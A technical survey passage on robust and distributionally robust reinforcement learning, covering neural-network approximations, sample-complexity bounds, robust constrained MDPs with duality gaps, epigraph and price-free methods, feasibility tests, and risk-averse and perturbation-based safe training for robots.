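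*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the two rectangular kinds of uncertainty set are the only ones that work with step-by-step recursion in full generality. Other sets can still be tractable in special cases. Ho and colleagues list sets in which a few underlying factors drive all the transition probabilities, and sets that couple different states in a limited way. Otherwise, a designer can enclose the real set in a rectangular one, which still gives a valid guarantee but may be too conservative.

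### Replacing the table with neural networks

Robust value iteration stores one number for each state and action. A robot arm with ten state dimensions, each divided into 100 levels, would have 10²⁰ states, which is too many to store individually. Methods for such problems instead store the values in a neural network and estimate the nominal model's averages from samples. They also need a shortcut for step 3, because a separate search at every state and action would take too long.

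Robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a total-variation set and learns from logged data. It fits one function α(*s*, *a*) to the whole dataset instead of searching separately for each pair, then fits the value network to the resulting worst-case targets. As with any dual multiplier, an inaccurate α only makes the estimate more cautious. But errors in the value network can go in either direction, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. The remaining bound depends on how well the networks can represent the true functions and how well the data cover the relevant states and actions.

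The total-variation formula needs only an ordinary average over next states, so one logged next state gives an unbiased estimate of the averaged term for any fixed α. The dual formula for a Kullback-Leibler set instead contains the logarithm of an average, with a multiplier λ. If the data contain only one next state for a given state-action pair, the formula for rewards reduces to *V*(*s*′) − λρ. Maximizing this over λ pushes λ toward zero and leaves *V*(*s*′), which gives no protection against shift.

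Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, handle this by training a generative model on the logged data and sampling several next states from it. Their method is a robust version of soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions that rewards randomness in the policy. One network predicts λ for all states and actions. Cui and colleagues prove that the exact version converges to the best robust policy when the number of actions is finite, but the proof doesn't cover the neural-network version for continuous actions. The computed worst case also depends on how accurate the generative model is and which states are sampled from it. Suppose the machine's next state is a failure with probability 0.001, and the algorithm draws 100 samples. About 90% of the time, none of them is a failure, and a Kullback-Leibler set can't add one because it only reweights the sampled states.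 On five control tasks, the method earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of ordinary soft actor-critic under perturbations, and it cut training time by more than 80% compared with robust fitted Q-iteration.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy in the direction that raises its value. In a robust problem, the worst-case model can change whenever the policy does. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that if the worst-case model is unique, the gradient can be computed as if that model were fixed. If several models tie, there may be no single gradient. In the two-mode machine, for example, the worst-case failure probability is 0.001 plus 0.01 times the larger of the two mode frequencies. This function has a kink at equal frequencies, where the worst case switches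 from one mode to the other, and the best policy lies at that kink.

For finite states and actions, Hafsi and colleagues compute the exact rate of change in each direction and use it to improve the policy at every step. They guarantee only that the limit points are stationary, meaning that no small change to the policy's parameters gives a first-order improvement, so a much better policy may exist elsewhere. In continuous problems they use neural networks and need the worst-case solution to be unique and stable, so the exact finite-state result no longer applies. An earlier method by Wang and colleagues (2023) guarantees a global optimum, but only for problems small enough to store in a table.

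*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines a learned adversary with a group of simulators that have different physical parameters. One network predicts 1/λ, which determines how much extra weight the calculation gives to bad next states. The method also gives more weight to simulators in which the current policy does badly, within a Kullback-Leibler limit. Kim and Sreenath show that an error in the predicted 1/λ changes the worst-case target only in proportion to the error's square, because the dual expression is flat at its maximum.

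That result covers only one of the approximations. The method also estimates the nominal distribution from a limited number of samples, and it collects the policy's experience in the nominal environment. A real worst case might push the robot into states it rarely visits there. The guarantee therefore no longer covers every model in the original ambiguity set.

A large radius can also make training unstable, because early policies do so badly in the worst case that there is little useful signal. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small radius and increase it as the policy improves. They use the fact that the robust value falls with the radius at a rate proportional to the average of λ:

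$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \rho} = -\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^{*}(s,a)\big]$$

A high average λ means that extra robustness would greatly reduce the current policy's performance, so the algorithm increases the radius more slowly. The formula averages λ over the states the policy visits under the worst-case model. In practice, Satheesh and colleagues average a network's predictions over stored experience, and they take a single update step instead of solving exactly for the next radius.

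The average return under perturbations was 24.1% higher than with non-robust training and with fixed or hand-designed radii. However, the radius update balances the pull towards the target radius against the performance lost to robustness. If the average λ stays positive, the two cancel at a radius below the target. The designer should check the radius at the end of training, because they can't claim protection at the target radius for a policy that never trained there.

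### How much data robust learning needs

Most research on data requirements assumes a simulator that can produce a next state for any chosen state and action. For *S* states and *A* actions, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\, \varepsilon^2}$$

samples to find a policy within ε of the best value, ignoring constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is a million samples for each state-action pair.

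One might expect robustness to require more data, but Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the answer depends on how the designer measures the difference between distributions. With total variation, the requirement is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2 \max\{1-\gamma,\ \rho\}\, \varepsilon^2}$$

which is never more than in the ordinary problem, up to constants and logarithms. If the radius is larger than 1 − γ, it is less. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better.

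The saving arises because the worst case sends some probability to the worst state at every step. With a radius of 0.1, the policy is sent there about once every ten steps, so rewards it might have earned 100 steps later hardly matter. The values of different states therefore vary less, and errors in the estimated transition probabilities have less effect. Chen and colleagues attribute the saving to this lower variance. The saving applies to finding the best worst-case policy, which may perform poorly in ordinary conditions.

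When the chi-squared divergence defines the uncertainty set, the set's shape depends strongly on the nominal probabilities at its centre. A small error in those probabilities changes which models the set contains, and the worst-case calculation can amplify the error. Shi and colleagues found that this can make the robust problem much harder than the ordinary one.

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the data requirement can also depend on the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples will miss the machine's failure, in which case failure has zero probability in every model in the estimated set. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far. The table applies the published formulas with γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.1 and a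 smallest positive probability of 0.001, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Divergence | Samples needed, relative to ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Total variation | One tenth |
| Chi-squared | Between 11 and 33 times as many |
| Kullback-Leibler | Between 11 and 350 times as many |

The ranges reflect gaps between what researchers have proved sufficient and what they have proved necessary. A radius of 0.1 permits different changes under each divergence, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. For Kullback-Leibler radii below about 0.0001, the requirement in this example is the same as for ordinary learning. Above about 6.9, the worst case can put all its probability on the worst possible outcome. The learner then only has to discover which outcomes are possible, which takes about 1,000 samples per state-action pair.

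A real robot can collect data only from the states it reaches. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) studies an agent that learns only by acting in the nominal environment. The worst-case model may often lead to states that the agent rarely or never reaches in that environment. For example, a robot that never skids in training can't learn how to recover from a skid, even though that skill may determine its worst-case reward.

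Ghosh and colleagues fit the values and the dual variable together, and encourage the agent to explore where its estimates are uncertain. They prove that the average shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks to zero as episodes accumulate, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of states. The proof requires a function class that suits the robust problem, and an ambiguity set that contains only transitions that are possible in the nominal environment. Without the second condition, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially. If a harm never occurs in training, the designer therefore has to add it to the simulator.

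## Keeping the safety constraint in the worst case

Robust value iteration protects one quantity, the reward. A safety budget adds a second, and the model that is worst for the reward may not be the one that is worst for the cost. Let *R*(π) be the lowest expected reward of policy π over the ambiguity set, and *C*(π) its highest expected cumulative cost. A robust constrained Markov decision process is then the problem

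$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Value iteration picks the best action in each state separately. This doesn't work with a cost budget, because the right action in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs in the others. In ordinary constrained problems, designers usually handle this by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward.

### An example with two models

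Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it works, and every working step also heats its motor, at a cost of 1. While working, the robot can request a pause, which lasts one step and brings neither reward nor cost. In one model a request succeeds with probability 0.75, and in the other with probability 0.25. The discount factor is 0.5 and the budget is 1.9. (The example restates one from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, where the constraint is a minimum amount of time in the second state.)

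If the policy requests a pause with probability *x* at each working step, and a request succeeds with probability *q*, the expected discounted number of working steps is 2/(1 + 0.5*qx*). The reward is lowest when pauses come easily, and the cost is highest when they don't:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{1+0.375x}, \qquad C(x) = \frac{2}{1+0.125x}$$

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
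| Never request a pause | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Request with probability 0.42 | 1.727 | 1.900 |
| Always request a pause | 1.455 | 1.778 |

The second policy is the best one within the budget. Fewer requests would exceed the budget, and more would give up reward.

### Why a price on cost can fail

The usual method replaces the constraint with a price λ for each unit of cost above the budget. This gives a penalized total, called the Lagrangian:

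$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For any penalty weight, the highest penalized reward is at least as high as the best reward achievable within the safety constraint. Strong duality means the two are equal for some weight, so the designer can search for that weight instead of handling the constraint directly.

In the example, no value of the multiplier λ makes the correct policy optimal. At λ ≈ 2.45, never requesting a pause and always requesting one both have a penalized total of 1.755, while the correct policy has 1.727. The difference of 0.027 is the duality gap. At a lower λ, never requesting a pause has the highest total, and at a higher λ, always requesting one does. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but for a requirement equivalent to a budget of 1, which no policy in the example can meet. With a budget of 1.9, their formulas give the gap of 0.027.

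In an ordinary constrained problem, strong duality holds as long as some policy stays strictly within the budget. The standard proof uses the fact that, for any two policies and any weighting, there is a third policy whose reward and cost are the weighted averages of theirs. This holds because all three policies face the same model. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) showed in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that it can fail when the worst model changes with the policy, so the proof doesn't carry over. The example from Ma and colleagues goes further, since it has an actual duality gap.

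A robot could close the gap here by choosing a policy at random once per episode. If it always requests pauses in 45% of episodes and never does in the rest, its worst-case cost is 1.9 and its worst-case reward is 1.755. Zhengfei Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 for a class of similarly randomized policies. The drawback is that in 55% of episodes, the robot follows a policy whose expected cost is over the budget.

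Robust value iteration on the single reward *r* − λ*c* finds one worst-case model for the combined reward, but the problem has two, one for the reward and one for the cost. At λ = 1, the combined reward in the example is zero at every step, so its total is zero under both models. Yet for the policy that always requests a pause, the worst-case reward minus the worst-case cost is −0.32.

Gradient methods can also get stuck at a poor policy, even when a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example with two models whose gradients conflict. Any small change to the policy that improves the objective under one model increases the constrained cost under the other. The two gradients cancel and the optimizer stops, although a larger change would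 improve the total. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy where it stops can be at least 1.69 worse than the best one, where each cumulative cost is between 0 and 10.

### Methods that adjust a price

In 2020, Reazul Russel, Mouhacine Benosman and Jeroen Van Baar proposed the robust constrained policy gradient. It estimates worst-case values and puts them into the ordinary policy-gradient formula, with a Lagrange multiplier for the safety constraint. Wang and colleagues object that the worst model depends on the policy, so the formula doesn't give the gradient of the worst-case value. Even when the worst model is unique, an algorithm has to take both the values and the state-visit frequencies from that model. Combining worst-case values with visit frequencies from the training environment can update the policy in the wrong direction. The method has no guarantee of convergence or feasibility.

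Wang and colleagues' own method, the robust primal-dual algorithm, uses the true gradients of both worst-case values. With policy parameters θ and the constraint written as a cost budget, each step is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{[0,\Lambda]}\Big(\lambda_t + \eta_t\big(C(\theta_t)-d\big) - \eta_t\nu_t\lambda_t\Big)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\Theta}\Big(\theta_t + \alpha_t\big(\nabla R(\theta_t) - \lambda_{t+1}\nabla C(\theta_t)\big)\Big)$$

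The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the safety limit and falls while the policy is below it. Here η and α are step sizes, and ν is a small number that shrinks over time and stabilizes the multiplier. "Proj" moves a value outside its permitted range to the nearest point in that range.

Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets within about ε of a stationary point, where neither update changes much, after on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps. They assume that gradients are smooth and that some policy stays under the budget by a margin ζ in the worst case. The returned policy exceeds the budget by at most 2ε, provided the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint stays below its cap Λ. A higher cap requires more steps, and the cap can be very high. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the best multiplier is 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), which is 2,000 for a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor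 of 0.99. The proof does not establish how close the policy's reward is to the best possible.

In the pause example, this kind of algorithm can swing between never requesting a pause and always requesting one. If the policy never requests a pause, the Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint must rise above 3 before the gradient increases requests. Once the policy always requests one, the multiplier must fall to about 2 before the gradient reduces them. Between those values, the gradient moves the policy towards one extreme or the other and away from the correct answer.

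Wang and colleagues tested their algorithm on randomly generated problems, an 8 × 8 frozen lake with holes, and a taxi task on a 5 × 5 map. The ambiguity set allowed an arbitrary next state with probability 0.2 or 0.3 at every step. Their algorithm and a heuristic based on the earlier approach both met the constraint in the worst case, but their algorithm earned more worst-case reward. Non-robust training didn't meet the constraint in the worst case.

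David Bossens proposed two other variants in 2023, both of which search for the transition model that makes the penalized total lowest. In the adversarial variant, a second learner chooses the transitions and improves gradually by gradient descent. This variant was among the top two algorithms in every test on inventory management and safe navigation. Bossens derived the gradients for both variants, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the budget. One reason for caution is that a single model has to represent the worst case for both reward and cost. In the pause example with a price below 1, the penalized total is lowest when pauses come easily. Always requesting a pause has a cost of 1.455 under that model, but the cost can reach 1.778 under a different one. An algorithm that checked the budget only under the model with the lowest penalized total would therefore underestimate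 the worst-case cost.

### Following one gradient at a time

The epigraph method of Kitamura and colleagues avoids adding gradients. The designer picks a target reward *y* and looks for a policy that meets both the target and the budget, by minimizing the larger of the two shortfalls:

$$\Delta_y(\pi) = \max\big\{\, y - R(\pi),\ C(\pi) - d \,\big\}$$

Each step follows the gradient of whichever shortfall is larger. If the smallest possible Δ is zero or less, the target is achievable and the algorithm tries a higher one. Otherwise, it tries a lower one. Each trial halves the range of possible targets. In the pause example, a target of 1.7 is achievable, but a target of 1.8 leaves a shortfall of about 0.02 even for the best policy. The search therefore converges to 1.727, which no choice of Lagrange multiplier would reach.

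The 2024 paper presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for the robust constrained problem, using on the order of ε⁻⁴ evaluations of worst-case values. That guarantee was wrong, and the paper now has an erratum. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that following the gradient of the worst case can also get stuck. Their counterexample has three states, two actions, two models and no budget. The optimizer stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy has a cost of 0.1. A small step towards the better policy lowers the cost under one model but raises it by more under the other. Only a large change in both states where the choice of action matters lowers the worst-case cost.

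A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. The 2026 paper proves that with several budgets, finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, even if the ambiguity set is rectangular and finite. At a discount factor of 0.9, where cumulative costs can reach 10, this holds for any error below about 0.37. Deciding whether any policy meets all the budgets is also NP-hard.

The counterexample also refutes a more general claim in the 2023 policy-gradient paper by Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik, that a global optimum is guaranteed for a single objective under almost any ambiguity set. Kitamura and colleagues prove that such a guarantee does hold if training can start in every state and either the worst-case model is unique for every policy or the ambiguity set is rectangular for each state and action. Under these conditions, the guarantee applies to minimizing one worst-case cost on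 its own, which is useful for checking whether a budget is achievable.

The error in the proof does not affect the experiments in the 2024 paper. They used five constraints and ten random seeds in three settings: a set of five random models, a Kullback-Leibler set and a single known model. In all three, the epigraph method quickly found a policy that met the constraints and had a low objective cost. The Lagrangian method and a version of it that averaged past policies each violated the constraints in some settings.

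### Dropping the search over targets

Trying many targets takes time because each one requires a new round of training. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, replace the search with a single problem. Suppose *J*(π) is the worst-case total of a non-negative quantity to be minimized, such as lost reward. Their method solves

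$$\min_{\pi}\ \max\big\{\, J(\pi)/\lambda,\ C(\pi) - d \,\big\}$$

With a large λ, the first term is small, so even a slight excess over the budget becomes the larger term. The optimizer then works on the cost. Once the policy is under budget, it works on *J*. At each step, the algorithm computes worst-case action values *Q* for the larger term and updates the policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \ \propto\ \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(-\alpha\, Q_t(s,a)\big)$$

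which makes costly actions less likely. In the pause example, with λ = 50 and lost reward measured from 2, the best solution has a worst-case cost of about 1.905, slightly above the budget. Ganguly and colleagues remove such excesses by tightening the budget in advance by a margin ξ.

If the best policy is known to stay under the budget by at least ξ, the method provably returns a policy that meets the budget and is within ε of the best objective after on the order of ε⁻² iterations. If ξ is unknown, the method sets it to zero, needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ iterations, and may return a policy that exceeds the budget by up to ε.

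Both results need two further assumptions, which are strong. One is that a single policy solves the combined problem from every starting state at once. The other is that for some β below 1,

$$\gamma\, P(s' \mid s,a) \le \beta\, P^0(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every model } P \text{ in the set}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the second condition prevents any transition from becoming more than about 1% likelier than in the nominal model. For a machine that fails with probability 0.001 per step, the ambiguity set could include a failure probability of 0.00101 but not 0.002. This is much stricter than excluding transitions that never happen in the nominal model, which is how Ganguly and colleagues explain the condition. The algorithm runs without the condition, and they didn't enforce it in their experiments. A designer who needs an ambiguity set that allows larger increases should therefore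 treat the method as a heuristic and check the worst-case cost of the policy it returns.

The experiments used a fixed λ of 50 and compared running times, in seconds, with the epigraph method:

| Task | Ganguly and colleagues | Epigraph, γ = 0.9 | Epigraph, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 48.6 | 190.5 | 290.2 |
| Random problem (15 states, 20 actions) | 78.4 | 290.2 | 453.1 |
| Frozen lake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 620.1 |
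| Garbage collection | 177.1 | 344.9 | 489.5 |

In the river task, a swimmer earns rewards at the banks but faces more dangerous water towards one end. Only Ganguly and colleagues' method found a policy within the budget. On the random problem, both methods met the constraint, and theirs earned more reward. However, the theory gives little support for λ = 50. With costs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it only limits the excess over the budget to 4, when the highest possible total cost is 100.

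### Repairing whichever limit fails

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, the method proposed by Ma and colleagues, also works without a price. It evaluates the worst-case reward and costs of the current policy, then does one of three things:

- If a constraint fails by more than a tolerance δ, it updates the policy to repair that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the level recorded so far, it updates the policy to raise the reward.
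- If everything holds, it saves the policy and records its reward as the new level.

The updates have the same exponential form as in Ganguly and colleagues' method, but use rewards instead of costs. The last step of the published pseudocode doesn't change the policy, so an implementation also needs a way to keep improving the reward after saving.

Ma and colleagues prove that after *T* iterations, the reward is within order 1/√*T* + *c* of the best, where *c* is the largest total-variation distance between any two models in the set at a single state and action. The tolerance δ, which limits how far the policy can exceed a budget, has to be of the same order. More training shrinks the 1/√*T* term but not *c*. An earlier version of the paper left out the dependence on *c*, and Ma and colleagues corrected it during peer review.

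The proof assumes that estimates of worst-case values are accurate and that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency under its worst model. Even then, the guarantee is weak when the uncertainty set is large. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary constrained training on the nominal model should have a bound with the same kind of leftover error. The theory therefore doesn't show that the robust version is safer, so the argument for using it depends on experiments.

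In a 4 × 6 grid world, both methods trained on a floor without slipping and had to keep the expected cost of hitting obstacles or leaving the grid below 0.2. The non-robust method learned the shortest path, which could break the limit on a slippery floor, while the robust method learned a longer, safer one. In a task where a car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06, raising gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003 led to much higher costs for the non-robust policy than for the robust one. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, robust training without a constraint got the highest reward but broke the limit. Rectified Robust Policy Optimization stayed within the limit and got a higher reward than a robust primal-dual method.

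### Telling an infeasible budget from a stuck optimizer

When training never finds a policy within the budget, there may be no such policy, or the optimizer may have missed it. For a single budget and a rectangular set, the designer can find out by ignoring the reward and minimizing the worst-case cost alone. This is an ordinary robust Markov decision process, so robust value iteration can solve it:

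$$C_{\min} = \min_{\pi}\ C(\pi)$$

If *C*_min is above *d*, training can't produce a policy that meets the budget. The designer has to give the robot safer actions, reduce the ambiguity set if the evidence allows it, or accept a higher budget. If *C*_min is at or below *d*, the problem is feasible and the optimizer is stuck. The cost-minimizing policy is a good place to restart, since it meets the budget. In the pause example, *C*_min is 1.778, so a budget of 1.9 is achievable but 1.7 isn't.

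Value iteration can show whether the budget is feasible before the estimates converge. If costs are non-negative, the budget is infeasible once an estimate that started from zero exceeds it, and feasible once an estimate that started from the highest possible cost falls to the budget or below.

With several budgets, the designer should first run this test on each one. A single failure proves that the problem is infeasible, but passing every test doesn't prove that one policy can meet all the budgets together. The designer can also add the costs, using any non-negative weights, and compare the lowest worst-case total that any policy can achieve with the same weighted sum of the budgets. If the total is higher, no policy can meet all the budgets, because the worst case of a sum is never more than the sum of the worst cases.

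For example, suppose the pausing robot has a budget of 1.8 for working steps and 0.1 for paused steps. It can meet either budget alone, since the lowest worst-case costs are 1.778 and zero. But every step is either working or paused, so the two costs always add up to 2, and the robot can't meet both budgets, which total only 1.9. If a problem passes all such tests and training still fails, it may remain unknown whether any policy can meet all the budgets, since deciding this is NP-hard in general.

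For large problems with neural networks, the minimum cost is an estimate. Finding a policy whose worst-case cost is reliably below the budget still proves that the budget is feasible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is infeasible. If the training log shows the Lagrange multiplier rising to its cap while the worst-case cost stays level above the budget, the designer should run a separate cost-only training from several starting policies. If the cost keeps swinging above and below the budget, feasible policies exist and the multiplier is probably causing the swings. The designer should then save the policies that meet the budget and switch to a method that follows one gradient at a time.

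## Approximations that avoid solving for the worst case

The constrained methods described so far must find the worst-case model for the current policy again after every update. In a large problem, this usually means training an adversary, a second learner that searches for the changes that hurt the policy most. The adversary adds computation, and it can make training unstable because each learner's updates change the problem the other is trying to solve.

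In one common design, an adversary takes over the robot's actions at random moments during training. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that on real hardware these takeovers could cause the collisions that safe learning should prevent. They add that the usual alternative, training across many simulated environments, requires a fast and accurate simulator, which engineers don't always have. According to *SPiDR*, robust methods are also less common in practice because they typically require major changes to existing training pipelines.

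Researchers have therefore developed substitutes that keep most of the ordinary training process. Some change how the algorithm estimates future cost, and others check the policy's actions while the robot operates.

### Averaging over the worst models

Suppose the designer has ten equally likely models of the deployment environment, and a policy's expected costs under them are 1, 2, ..., 10. Domain randomization uses the mean, 5.5. A more cautious designer could use the conditional value at risk, such as the mean of the worst 20%, which is (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5. Computing it only requires sorting the costs.

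The result is also a worst case over an ambiguity set. Imagine an opponent who can change the weights of the ten models, but can't raise any weight above 0.5, five times its original value of 0.1. The opponent does the most damage by putting half the weight on each of the two costliest models, and the expected cost is again 9.5. For original weights *p*ᵢ, costs *C*ᵢ and a worst share α,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{q}\Big\{ \sum_i q_i C_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \sum_i q_i = 1 \Big\}$$

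At α = 1, only the original weights are permitted, so the result is the mean. At α = 0.1, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst model, which gives a cost of 10.

A similar equivalence holds for every coherent risk measure, meaning one with these four properties:

- If one policy costs at least as much as another under every model, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every cost adds the same amount to the risk.
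- Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- The risk of a weighted average of two sets of costs is at most the weighted average of their risks.

Any coherent risk measure equals the highest expected cost over a set of reweighted distributions, and the choice of measure determines the set. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, extend this connection to sequential decisions with very general state and action spaces. They treat the problem as a game against nature and show that, for certain ambiguity sets, minimizing the worst-case expected cost is the same as minimizing a coherent risk measure.

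Reweighting can't add a model that the designer left out. In the earlier example with ten simulators, the mean cost is within the budget of 1.4, but the mean of the worst 20% is (0.5 + 5.5)/2 = 3.0, so a risk-averse designer would reject the action. The designer would also reject it using any other worst share below about 56%. Without the tenth simulator, every coherent risk measure would equal 0.5, and the designer would accept the action.

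### Risk-averse training in one environment

Queeney and Benosman base a training method on this equivalence, called risk-averse model uncertainty or RAMU. It collects data in a single environment and creates the other models by altering the recorded steps:

1. Take a recorded step from state *s* to state *s′*.
2. Draw five random vectors *x*, with every entry between −0.2 and 0.2, and compute an altered next state *s* + (*s′* − *s*)(1 + *x*) from each one, coordinate by coordinate.
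3. Estimate the future cost from each altered state and sort the five estimates.
4. Train the cost estimate towards a weighted average of the five, with the most weight on the highest. Do the same for reward, with the most weight on the lowest.

If the robot moved 10 cm forward in the recorded step, it moves between 8 and 12 cm in the altered versions. The experiments used the Wang transform, a risk measure from insurance pricing. For five samples, its weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, from the highest cost to the lowest. Costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would have a weighted average of about 3.9, compared with a mean of 3.

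The method ranks reward and cost separately, so it can use a different worst case for each, as the robust constrained problem requires. The equivalent opponent chooses new weights at every state and action, so the ambiguity set is rectangular. Queeney and Benosman prove the equivalence for the exact risk measure, but the algorithm uses neural networks and five samples to estimate that measure. They warn that the protection depends on the designer's choice of model distribution and risk measure.

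The percentage changes can't turn a straight step into a sideways slip. If the robot didn't move sideways in a recorded step, its sideways movement is zero in all five versions, because any percentage of zero is zero.

### Searching for the worst next state

RAMU draws its altered states at random. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, search for harmful ones instead. Their ambiguity set is similar to a Wasserstein set, and contains every transition model within a given transport cost of the nominal one. They prove that, under mild conditions, the worst model in the set can be found by moving the nominal next states:

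$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim P^0}\big[V_c(g(\hat s'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim P^0}\big[d(\hat s', g(\hat s'))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *V*_c is the expected future cost from a state, *g* maps each next state to a new position, and *d* is the transport cost of that move. The search is now over movements of states, which a neural network can represent, rather than over whole distributions.

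In the experiments, *d* is the squared percentage change in the recorded step, averaged over coordinates. One small network learns the changes that raise cost the most, and another learns those that lower reward the most. The method still uses an adversary, but only on stored data, so the robot never experiences the changes during training.

The 2% limit on the typical change applied to the average over the stored data, so a network could leave 99% of the steps alone and change the rest by 20%, since 0.01 × 0.2² equals 0.02². The theorem's limit is stricter because it applies to each state and action separately. Queeney and colleagues note that exceeding the limit only adds robustness. A bigger concern is that the network may not have found the most harmful change, which would make the estimated worst-case cost too low, whereas stopping a dual search early makes it too high.

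Both papers used the same five simulated tasks with a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each step had a cost of 0 or 1, and the budget was 100 over 1,000 steps. Both papers then tested the policies in environments with a different pole length, torso length or body density. Reward and cost in the table are relative to ordinary safe training.

| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
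|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with the Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Optimal-transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary acting 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary acting 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Domain randomization over the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
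| Domain randomization over another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Most of RAMU's improvement came from altering the next states, since taking a plain average over them already raised the safe share from 51% to 74%. The risk measure added another six percentage points. The gains varied by task, with the safe share rising from 69% to 79% on the cart and from 34% to 98% on the running four-legged robot.

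Optimal-transport perturbations were about as safe as the stronger adversary, earned more reward, and had the lowest safety cost during training. The adversary had the highest safety cost during training, even on the four-legged robot, where its policies had almost none at test time. Domain randomization earned the most reward when it varied the parameter that the tests changed, but gave little protection when it varied a different one.

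Even so, 13% of the policies trained with optimal-transport perturbations exceeded the budget. The tests included changes much larger than those assumed in training, such as a torso one-third of its normal length, and Queeney and colleagues didn't expect the policies to be safe in every test. Each method's guarantees cover only the models in its ambiguity set.

### A penalty where simulators disagree

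*SPiDR* keeps domain randomization and adds a penalty to the cost in places where the simulators may be wrong. The penalty comes from an upper bound on the real cost. Let *P*\* be the real transition model and *P*_ξ a simulator with physical parameters ξ, drawn from a distribution μ. For any policy π,

$$C_{P^*}(\pi) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big] \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_1(P_\xi, P^*)(s,a)\big]$$

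The first term is the average cost in simulation. In the second, *L*_C is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states, and the inner average is over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for small errors recurring at every step. With γ = 0.99 and an *L*_C of 2 per metre, an average error of 1 mm per step could add 99 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.198 to the expected cost. A policy with a budget of 1.4 would then need an average cost of about 1.2 or less in simulation.

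The idealized method adds a penalty to each step's cost. The penalty is γ*L*_C/(1 − γ) times the largest Wasserstein distance between any simulator and reality at that state and action. A policy that keeps this penalized cost within the budget in simulation also meets the original budget in reality. The penalty is larger than the bound requires, because summing discounted costs over an episode already contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

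Nobody can compute this penalty without real data, so the practical version measures how much the simulators disagree:

1. Sample a batch of simulators for training, each with a further group of *n* simulators for comparison.
2. At each step, give the same state and action to all *n* comparison simulators and record their predicted next states.
3. Compute the variance of the predictions for each coordinate and add these up to get *v*(*s*, *a*).
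4. Replace the step's cost *c* with *c* + λ*v*, and continue the episode in the original simulator.
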